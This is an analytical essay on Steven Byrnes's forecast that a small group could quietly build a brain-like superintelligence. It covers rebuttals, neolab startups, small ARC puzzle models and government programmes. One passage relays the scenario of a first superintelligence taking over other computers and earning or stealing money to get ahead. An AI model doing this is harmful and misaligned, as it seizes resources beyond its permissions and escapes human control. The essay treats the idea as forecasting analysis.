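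The record isn't enough to confirm either expectation, because both are about how the new paradigm would differ from language models. It also offers some evidence against quick refinement. OpenAI published its mistaken scaling rules in 2020, and DeepMind didn't correct them until 2022, although some of the world's best-funded researchers were working on language models. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with one older training procedure unless they kept the batches of examples small. An outsider with a new paradigm would have nobody else's experience to learn from and would probably have to find many such problems alone. But OpenAI's mistake did little harm in small models, so if the new paradigm worked at small scale, the outsider might never need to solve the problems that appear only in large models.

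## Could a small group go from an obscure idea to superintelligence unnoticed?

In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes says he expects a small group to find a new paradigm and turn it into a superintelligence with few chips, little work and almost no warning. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability.) He guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance instead expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

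### Byrnes's case, step by step

Byrnes's argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which he thinks is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units with about six layers each. It starts out random and learns from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the African savannah.

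Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce general intelligence, and that language models don't have this algorithm. Nobody has found it yet. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, but the theories contradict each other, and no simulation of them does anything impressive.

Such an AI would not need special training for each job. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, without a redesigned brain, and Byrnes expects a single AI design to learn any job in the same way.

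Most of his numbers are guesses, and he presents them as guesses.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | About one gaming graphics card | More than 1,000 times as much for GPT-4 |
| Work from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | Millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models |
| Time this takes | 0 to 2 years | |
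| Length of a training run | A couple of weeks | Decades for a human being |
| Who could build it once the method is known | Tens of thousands of actors | About five giant companies |
| Arrival of the new paradigm | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 | |

In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, because a single gaming card might take many months. Renting ten H100s for two weeks would cost about $10,000 at $3 per chip-hour. He bases the compute figure on his views about what the brain calculates, and doesn't defend it in this essay.

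Byrnes thinks it will take a lot of work to find the method and get it to do anything that language models can't. His unusual claim is that getting from there to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years. At the low end, a single training run would go from useless to superintelligent, perhaps within a week.

### Why the method would look unimpressive until late

Language models learn mostly by imitating human writing, so they quickly become good at things people have already written about. Byrnes thinks this also limits them, because it is unclear how imitation could take them far beyond what people know.

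A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but taking it far beyond that level took very little more. He also gives the example of deaf children who had never been exposed to a grammatical language and together created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would never create one.

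For most of its development, the new AI would be worse than a language model at nearly everything, so investors and large labs would have little reason to look at it. Byrnes thinks whatever stops such an AI from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once researchers had removed those obstacles, they could make the AI bigger and faster, and run a million copies that share what they learn.

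The developers might never sell an earlier version. A project this cheap doesn't need revenue to pay for chips, and engineers could spend their time improving the AI instead of preparing a product. The group also wouldn't need much secrecy at first. Byrnes thinks the dangerous work is already happening in public, in papers and free software about toy models that few people take seriously. In an interview in February 2026, he compared this to inventing a heat tile for a spacecraft, which aircraft makers would ignore because it doesn't make aeroplanes better.

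### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a version of this scenario in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He predicted that at some point a single AI would leap far ahead of everything else in ability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. It would do this by improving its own design, then using the better design to improve itself again. He also expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

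Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human feedback, disagreed. In a 2018 essay on the speed of AI progress, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has been growing, so he still expected a fast transition. He reasoned that somebody will have a very powerful AI before anybody has an incredibly powerful one. The weaker AI would already be changing the economy and attracting investment, and a small group would have to compete with an enormous industry.

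In 2022 Christiano cited the small-group prediction as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement about how science works. He did not call it a failed prediction, though Byrnes wrote that he had in *Foom & Doom 1* until a reader pointed out the error. Christiano has also written that the idea of a small group suddenly taking over the world looks even more "improbable and crazy" than it used to. Neither Christiano's nor Yudkowsky's main prediction can be judged yet, because world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one.

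Investment in AI provides some indirect evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that Christiano's view led people to expect massive investment before the decisive systems arrived, while Yudkowsky expected little economic effect beforehand. The investment has since happened, and Greenblatt treats it as about two-to-one evidence for Christiano's gradual view, which is too weak to change the mind of someone who was very confident in Yudkowsky's.

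A smaller test, by contrast, favored Yudkowsky on the speed of progress. He gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such results in July 2025. But these are two of the richest labs, and they got there within days of each other, which looks much more like Christiano's picture of the industry.

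Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky about the small group and the sudden leap, but he doesn't think the leap requires an AI that improves itself. He thinks that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too, and the critical part will be over. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he loosely credits Christiano with the idea that researchers quickly get the most out of an approach. Christiano sees this as a reason to expect few sudden jumps, but Byrnes uses it to support his case for one.

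### Wouldn't weaker versions come first?

Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. The exceptions he offers are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

Of these examples, only nuclear fission resembles what Byrnes is worried about, and it is an awkward fit. A few scientists discovered fission in 1938, but building the first bombs took a government programme with more than 100,000 workers. Byrnes could answer that his algorithm needs no equivalent of a uranium plant. That is true if he is right about how much compute it needs, but the fission example isn't evidence that he is.

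Greenblatt replies to the essay that researchers will have poor versions of the new method before they have a good one. A poor version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts. Someone with a large data centre could run it anyway, and would probably use it to automate much of AI research. Greenblatt expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also points out that one could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but getting from that core to today's models took many years of research.

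Developers could also combine an early version with a language model, which would make it useful sooner, so people would notice it sooner. Byrnes doubts that the combination would work. He compares the language model to a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat Bob's words. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she says "huh?" and tries to make sense of it, and the module would get in the way of that learning.

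Byrnes's main answer is that gradual progress would require an obstacle that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for the missing trick in roughly 100,000 papers about the details of the brain.

Another commenter suggests a possible obstacle. The brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements, because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful. If there are 20, researchers who had found 12 of them might have an AI that was as capable as an unskilled worker, or one that was very capable but absurdly expensive to run. Somebody else replied that the order matters. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have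 nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Both accounts are plausible, and which one applies depends on whether researchers reinvent the brain's algorithm or copy it.

In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human Go player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours. Greenblatt warns that such a run makes progress look misleadingly fast. He estimates that a strongly superhuman player would take 30 to 300 times as much compute as a skilled one. Nobody could pay for 300 times the compute of a frontier model, but 300 times $10,000 is $3 million, which many startups could raise. So if Byrnes's compute figure is anywhere near right, Greenblatt's factor doesn't rule out a small group.

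### Is the brain simple enough to copy?

A short algorithm can still be very hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. People have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns. Byrnes takes their failure as a sign that there is something left to discover, but it is equally a sign that the discovery could take a very long time. He accepts this and says it could take more than 25 years.

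Greenblatt thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch. Another reader, who has modeled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suspects that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that other parts of the brain make the difference. In that case, the next AI would be a language model with additions, and the large labs already have the language models. Byrnes replies that AI researchers already know the useful tricks in those other parts, such as learning from rewards, but are missing the cortex.

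Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. One commenter observes that they match the transformer but don't do much better. He infers that they all face the same bottleneck and that most gains come from scale, so there may be no far better algorithm to find. This is decent evidence that nobody will replace the transformer with something 1,000 times as efficient at learning from text. It is weaker evidence about Byrnes's claim, because researchers train all these designs in much the same way on much the same data. If the limit comes from learning by imitation, swapping one design for another wouldn't remove it.

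The hardware figure is even less certain. Another commenter estimates that one human lifetime of thinking takes around $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which cost about $200,000 to run in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. That is about 60 times as many operations as ten H100s would do in two weeks at 40% of their top speed, but a startup could still afford it. However, the estimate holds only if someone already knows an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, and the first version that works is unlikely to be that efficient.

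### Couldn't the large labs run the same idea at vast scale?

A large lab that knew the method could still overtake the outsider, even if the outsider's costs were low. Greenblatt expects new abilities to appear first where there is the most compute, and the data centres built for language models would also be available for the new method.

Byrnes argues that the large labs won't look at the method while it seems irrelevant, and that by the time it seems relevant, it may be too late to compete. He thinks the first superintelligence could quickly take over other computers, earn or steal money, and use the extra chips to get further ahead.

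This is much more plausible at one end of his range than at the other. Large labs have typically taken up outside ideas within about nine months, so they would have time to copy the new AI if it needed two years to get from its first impressive result to superintelligence, but not if it needed two weeks. The small amount of work would also help a frontier lab as well as a small group. Thirty person-years would keep a group of 15 busy for two years, while a frontier lab could put hundreds of people on the problem within a week. Research doesn't divide up neatly enough for them to finish in a month, but they could follow many leads at once.

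So a small group could reach superintelligence unnoticed only if the new paradigm is cheap and either the last stretch is very short or the group recognises what it has and hides it. Byrnes mentions secrecy mainly as something a responsible group would need if it wanted to slow down and test its AI.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He says he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. The estimate covers only this extreme version, whereas Byrnes's scenario allows up to two years. Greenblatt thinks sudden breakthroughs in general are more likely. He gives about a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of normal AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and thinks people in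 AI safety somewhat underrate the possibility.

### How language models have done since

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would never become superintelligent, whatever developers added to them. He expected them to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a code editor.

They have not become superintelligent, but the second prediction has held up poorly, at least in mathematics, where they have done things no search engine has. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published advances on ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each advance cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had tried without success.

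In the February 2026 interview, Byrnes said he had never had a firm view on how far language models would get, but would probably have guessed too low. He withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau". He said chess programs haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He now claims that there are some things language models will never do as well as people.

The main ability Byrnes thinks language models lack is building new knowledge on top of new knowledge for years. A language model keeps most of what it knows in its weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. It can work with new ideas in its context window, the text it is currently processing, but Byrnes doesn't think a whole new science would fit there. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new training data, and thinks they would get nowhere,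 although humans in a similar position invented language, mathematics and industry.

An obvious fix is to train models on their own discoveries, or to train each new model on the discoveries of the last. Byrnes expects the models to learn their own mistakes too and get steadily worse. This prediction is the easiest part of his view to test. If a lab gets a language model to keep learning for months and improve, it will have removed the limitation his case depends on, and the large labs will probably reach superintelligence first.

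By the summer of 2026, Byrnes also had a reply to the results in mathematics. He argued that mathematicians who study an AI's proof can usually understand it with concepts they already have, and that this is a small step compared with the 200 years people spent building up modern number theory. The reply is reasonable, but it sets a much higher bar than the search engine did. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to turn his view into predictions about what language models will and won't do.

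In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* that defends his forecast of a sudden leap and points to his work on efficiency gains. To the extent that language models did improve through a long series of better algorithms, he attributes this to their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share. He leaves open whether language models will reach superintelligence first.

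The progress of 2026 makes his scenario less likely, even if he is right about the brain. Each year that language models keep improving, the frontier labs get another chance to reach superintelligence before anyone finds the new paradigm, or to find it themselves with their models' help.

### What the Riemann hypothesis shows

Byrnes argued in 2025 that a far better kind of AI could be possible even though nobody has found it yet. He gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. "I guess it's hard", he wrote. He doubted that billions of dollars would necessarily have produced a proof, and added that the proof might turn out to be simple, because many proofs look elegant once found.

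On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Two organisations that specialise in such proofs endorsed it the next day.

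Byrnes's logical point still holds. The lack of a proof for 167 years was no sign that the hypothesis was unprovable, and a simple learning algorithm could likewise exist without anyone having found it yet. But the proof doesn't make it any more likely that such an algorithm exists.

The example no longer shows a discovery that spending can't produce. Companies spent billions on general AI rather than on prime numbers, and then an employee of one of them used that AI to solve the problem. If someone discovers a new learning algorithm in the same way, they will probably be at a large lab.

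The story supports Byrnes on the question of warning. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis. The proof arrived three months later. However, half of a good AI can be very valuable, unlike half a proof. Sudden success after a long silence is also normal in mathematics, so we can't infer from this case whether AI would develop the same way.

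The proof is also inelegant. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Somebody may still find a short proof. But if the secret of the brain is similarly messy, 30 person-years would look very optimistic.

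Finally, a computer can check a proof line by line, but researchers can only find out whether a new learning algorithm works by training something with it. If Byrnes is right about compute, each attempt would cost around $10,000, so a lab could make about 4,000 of them for the roughly $42 million that GPT-4's training run would cost today.

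## Who outside the large labs is looking for a successor to today's models?

Many people outside the frontier labs are trying to replace or extend the language model, and the best known have far more money than the small group in Byrnes's scenario. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites one count of more than 40 research-first AI startups, or "neolabs", that had together raised over $40 billion since 2024. A narrower count included 29 startups with $23 billion. Most neolabs have nothing to sell yet. A few university and company researchers are getting striking results from tiny models, and governments are building some AI of their own.

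### The startups

| Company | What it wants to change | Money | Founders came from | Best public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | At least $3 billion | OpenAI | None |
| Discovery Loop | Who does the research | $1.2 billion | Google | None |
| Flapping Airplanes | How much data training needs | $1.2 billion | Stanford | None known |
| AMI | What a model predicts | $1 billion | Meta | 73% success in a simulated maze |
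| Ineffable Intelligence | Where experience comes from | About $1 billion | DeepMind | None known |
| Unconventional AI | The chips | $475 million | Intel | Small generated images |
| Core Automation | When a model learns | About $100 million | OpenAI, Google | None known |
| Pathway | How a model reasons | $10 million by 2024 | Google, universities | 29.5% on a puzzle test |

These sums buy a lot of compute. At $3 per chip-hour, $1.2 billion would rent about 46,000 H100s for a year. OpenAI had about 19 times as much compute for research and training at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 870,000 H100s. A startup with $1.2 billion would need a 19-fold efficiency gain to match OpenAI, while a group with 1,000 H100s would need an 870-fold gain. This assumes that the startup spent nothing on salaries and OpenAI bought no more chips. A 19-fold gain would still require a huge discovery, but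 Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with a much larger gain at frontier scale.

Core Automation has explained its idea most fully. Its founders are Jerry Tworek, who pushed large-scale reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead the pre-training of Google's Gemini models. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with them, describes their complaint that today's models do nearly all their learning before release. A user can put new information into the context window, but the window fills up and the next conversation starts without it. A developer can update the weights instead, but this takes a lot of data and can erase what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The founders want a network with a way of learning built into its design, so that it can learn from experience while people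 use it and keep what it learns.

Tworek once believed that enough reinforcement learning was the last thing AI needed to become as generally capable as people, and in 2024 he thought this might happen in 2025. He changed his mind because labs train models on tasks much like the ones they test them on, so scores rise faster than usefulness. He thinks reinforcement learning resembles learning to kick a ball, where you try, watch where the ball goes and adjust. People learn mathematics differently, by reading definitions and thinking ideas through, often with no outside reward.

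Anil separately objects to the transformer's limited depth. A transformer has at most about a hundred layers, so it can do only a fixed number of calculation steps before it produces the next word. Reasoning models get round this by writing more words, which is slow and expensive. Anil also insists that a new design must run efficiently on real hardware. That is sensible, but such a design would also help the large labs, which could run it on the chips they already own.

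Byrnes thinks language models can't learn over long periods, so success here would matter more than another high test score. Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk*, an investor research report, puts Core Automation's confirmed funding at roughly $100 million and notes that it has no product. The company has to show an advantage before larger labs build similar ideas into their existing products. In August, Axios (2026) reported a filing in which the company sought up to $500 million more. It also plans to automate its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

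### Learning from the world instead of text

Yann LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI, in Paris. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. In its launch statement (Conffab, *AMI Labs*, 2026), the company argues that predicting the next piece of data works well for language but badly for data from cameras and other sensors, because much of that data is unpredictable.

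A model that has to predict every pixel in a video of a windy street wastes computation predicting how each leaf will move. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), first turns the scene into a compact description and then predicts only how that description will change. A robot can use such a "world model" to compare possible actions before it moves.

AMI's researchers have extended this to longer plans. In *H-JEPA* (2026), Wancong Zhang, LeCun and three colleagues stack several world models. Each level predicts further ahead and more abstractly than the level below, and gives that lower level intermediate goals. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reports that three levels raised the success rate in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%. Planning also took much less compute than it did on a single level.

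This is a big improvement on an earlier version of the same method. It is little evidence of how AMI compares with the frontier labs, whose best-known models do quite different tasks. French Tech Journal also describes a second AMI project, RoboJEPA, in which researchers scaled a model for several kinds of robot to 8 billion parameters and found that planning improved with compute. If that holds, AMI will also need large amounts of compute. Its researchers publish their papers and release code, so the large labs can start copying a result as soon as it looks good.

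David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reports that his company aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning and has hired the researcher who led the reinforcement learning work on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft. In 2025 that researcher was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

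Silver and Tworek, both former lab researchers and experts in reinforcement learning, have drawn opposite conclusions about it. Silver has the better record of results, but they come from games, which have a clear winner and which a computer can play millions of times in a simulator. Nobody has a simulator for running a company or founding a new science, and Tworek objects that much of what people learn never comes with a score. If Silver finds a way around this, the case for needing human data would be much weaker.

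### The quietest company and the newest one

Safe Superintelligence has told the public the least. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and then co-founded OpenAI, started it in 2024. Rojas puts its reported valuation at $32 billion and says it has released no research or product. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that today's models generalise much worse than people, and that he had ideas about why but couldn't discuss them freely. He also argued that his company was closer to the large labs in research compute than it seemed, because they use so much of theirs to serve customers.

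He has a point. The $3 billion the company had raised by 2025 would rent about 114,000 H100s for a year, roughly an eighth of what OpenAI devotes to research and training. The company fits the lone-group scenario better than any other startup here. It has money, wants to build superintelligence directly, and doesn't need to sell anything along the way. It also keeps quiet, though it could just as easily be quiet because it has found nothing.

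Discovery Loop appeared only in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that its founders are Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all formerly of Google. They want AI to do much of the work of research. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) writes that the company has 43 people and has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He says productivity per person is at least ten times what the team has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he doesn't name. He gives no benchmark scores, though a small group of companies has seen early results.

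Other startups have narrower aims. Flapping Airplanes, which Rojas says has a couple of dozen staff and a valuation of $6 billion, wants to train models on less data and make fuller use of chips. Asher Spector, one of its founders, argues that even a 10% performance boost for every chip would be worth a great deal. A boost of that size would be far from a breakthrough, but it would make a good business, and the best customers would be the companies with the most chips.

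TypeSafe came out of secrecy in September with a model named Jev. Daws (2026), in *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic*, says Jev is meant to automate decisions inside software and describes TypeSafe's founder as a co-inventor of ChatGPT. Unconventional AI wants to replace the chips that AI models run on. Its Un-0 models generate pictures with up to 16,384 linked oscillators, devices that send out a signal at regular intervals. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, the oscillators are simulated for now, and the training pictures came from two standard research collections. If physical oscillator chips worked, an outsider might need much less electricity but would still need someone to manufacture the chips.

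### How far outside are they?

All these companies count as outside developers, but hardly any of them is an obscure group that nobody is watching. Most of the founders were senior people at OpenAI, Google or Meta, and their old colleagues know what they worked on and what they believe. Axios reports that Core Automation has also hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Some of these companies' funding comes from the established AI industry. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop and Safe Superintelligence, and its venture arm GV backed Flapping Airplanes. An investor doesn't automatically get to see a company's methods, but it hears about the company's progress and may get the first chance to buy. Discovery Loop's progress would be hard to keep secret because it also has more than 200 individual investors, including Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, who runs a rival company.

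Researchers who leave the frontier labs also sometimes return. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of the founders of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI. A frontier lab that wants an outsider's idea can offer the inventors their old jobs, more chips and a large pay package. Some will refuse, but it would be surprising if a dozen such startups all kept an important method from the labs for years.

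### Small models that are good at puzzles

Some of the most interesting results come from models that a student could train. Many of these models tackle the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires little knowledge, so a model can't do well just by training on a lot of text.

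In 2025, Sapient Intelligence, a startup in Singapore, introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters and learned to solve each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. The model alternates between two small networks, one fast and one slow, a design its inventors compared to the brain.

The comparison may have had little to do with the model's success. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, found that the two-speed design raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39%. Having the model improve its answer over several rounds, and correcting it after each round during training, raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. A small group with a good result can easily be wrong about why its method works, and will then probably struggle to apply it to other problems.

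Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) developed the idea further in *Less is More* by simplifying it. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from a Samsung lab in Montreal, uses one two-layer network with at most 7 million parameters. It keeps the puzzle, its current answer, and a scratchpad of numbers in memory. It updates the scratchpad six times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Reusing the same two layers lets the tiny network do many steps of calculation without the extra words that Anil complains about.

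| Test | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard sudokus | 55% | 87% |
| Hard mazes | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder set | 5% | 8% |

When its results came out, TRM beat several well-known language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the ARC puzzles with less than 0.01% of their parameters. Newer language models have overtaken it. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

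These small models are also specialized. For the ARC tests, their developers train them on the example pairs from the test puzzles themselves, so a model needs more training before it can answer a new puzzle. This makes them more expensive than they look. The foundation puts the cost at $1.48 per puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM.

Pathway's newest model avoids that step. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 150 million parameters that reads the examples one after another and updates its memory as it goes, while its weights stay fixed. The model then works on the answer through repeated calculation, without putting any of it into words. Zuzanna Stamirowska, Pathway's chief executive, thinks developers have glued reasoning in words on top of the transformer, and that transformers are badly suited to learning from experience over time (interviewed in Lorica,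 2026, *What Comes After Transformers?*).

Pathway's model solved 118 of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%, at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, scored 34.2% on its lowest effort setting at $0.04 per puzzle. After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, Luna still cost about 11 times as much as Pathway's model.

That comparison favors Pathway because it sets the rental cost of Pathway's chips against the price OpenAI charges its customers. Engdahl and colleagues also report another full run with the same score that cost $0.0027 per puzzle. At that cost, Pathway's model would be only about three times cheaper than OpenAI's. They describe the evaluation by researchers from Bielik AI and New York University as independent, though the evaluators are co-authors of the paper.

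The model sorted up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 answers completely right. When the puzzle included one example with eight bars, it got about half completely right. A general reasoner should be able to extend a rule to larger cases, but this model seems to learn a rule from the examples it sees without reliably extending it.

### Do the puzzle results carry over to other tasks?

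Sapient's approach has had limited success beyond grids. Engdahl and colleagues cite a later model, HRM-Text, which applies the approach to language and does well on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. But HRM-Text has only a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and though its results are strong for a small model, it is far from matching a frontier model that can work on a software project for a day.

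Pathway has tested its new model only on ARC-like puzzles. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), an earlier paper on the same family of designs, found that its model performed about as well on language as GPT-2 at the same size. Engdahl and colleagues say early experiments with up to 600 billion parameters show "Transformer-like scaling laws". If so, the design still works at large sizes, which many alternatives don't. But if it improves with compute only about as fast as a transformer does, it has no advantage that grows with scale, and the labs' extra chips would help them as much as before.

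Pathway also keeps its exact update rules and training recipe secret. If either design turned out to matter, rivals would find Pathway's harder to copy than Samsung's TRM, which Jolicoeur-Martineau explained in enough detail for anyone to rebuild.

### What governments build, and what they only pay for

It helps to distinguish between the ways governments are involved in AI, because a government that buys a chatbot for its civil servants is no closer to a breakthrough than any other customer.

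| Role | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Builds AI | State-backed institutes in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen | Department of Energy laboratories |
| Funds research or companies | A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan | The defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation |
| Buys AI | Ministries, cities, the armed forces | The Pentagon and other departments |
| Tests or oversees it | The Cyberspace Administration | CAISI |

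Since a 2017 national plan, China's stated goal has been to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting industries and public services to use AI, so we can learn little from it about new methods.

Some Chinese institutes build models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a language model trained on Chinese chips, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes open-weight models. All of these models belong to the current paradigm. China's strongest models now come from companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and some of the researchers behind Wu Dao went on to found or join such companies.

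The clearest state-backed search for an alternative to today's models is at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead it. Zhu thinks language models have too little understanding of cause and effect and no goals of their own, and he wants AI that learns many tasks from small amounts of data. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual child in a simulated home, and compared its abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. The programme is a serious alternative, but it hasn't produced a public result comparable to a frontier model's.

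In the United States, companies do most AI development. The Pentagon became a customer in 2025, when it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, goes further by directing the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI models for science. Argonne, one of the department's laboratories, had just announced plans for a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to perhaps 250,000 H100s. That would be very large for a government machine, but less than half the computing capacity xAI had at the end of 2025.

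Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 as a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Despite its alarming name, it may be the least like a laboratory of the groups in this section. A task force can advise, coordinate and commission work, but setting one up is not the same as training a model. It could grow into a programme to build AI, which would be harder to see inside the intelligence community.

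### Why a state is different from a startup

A startup usually has to choose between compute and secrecy, because raising money means telling investors something about its work. Safe Superintelligence has partly avoided this choice thanks to its founder's reputation. A state can avoid it completely by paying out of a secret budget, threatening employees with prison if they talk, and using its own data centres or taking over private ones. The United States spent more than $100 billion on intelligence in 2024. A twentieth of that would rent around 200,000 H100s for a year.

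Hiding a big programme is still difficult. Its data centres need power lines and cooling that satellites can see, though a government can lie about what the data centres are for. The people are harder to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. If 50 of the world's best-known AI researchers stopped publishing, somebody would notice that too. China also faces American export controls, which limit the chips it can buy.

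### Britain's secret cryptography

In one well-documented case, a government reached an important idea years before anyone else. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which was slow and risky. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. In *The Story of Non-Secret Encryption*, a history he wrote in 1987, he describes how he got an idea from an old report by an American telephone company. The report described a scheme in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line and later subtracted it, so the sender needed no secret. By 1970 Ellis had shown that something similar was possible in principle for written messages, but he couldn't find a mathematical function that would do it.

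Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a method of public-key encryption in 1973, by his own account in about half an hour. The receiver multiplies two very large prime numbers and gives out only the product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding it requires the two primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them. Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found another method that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line.

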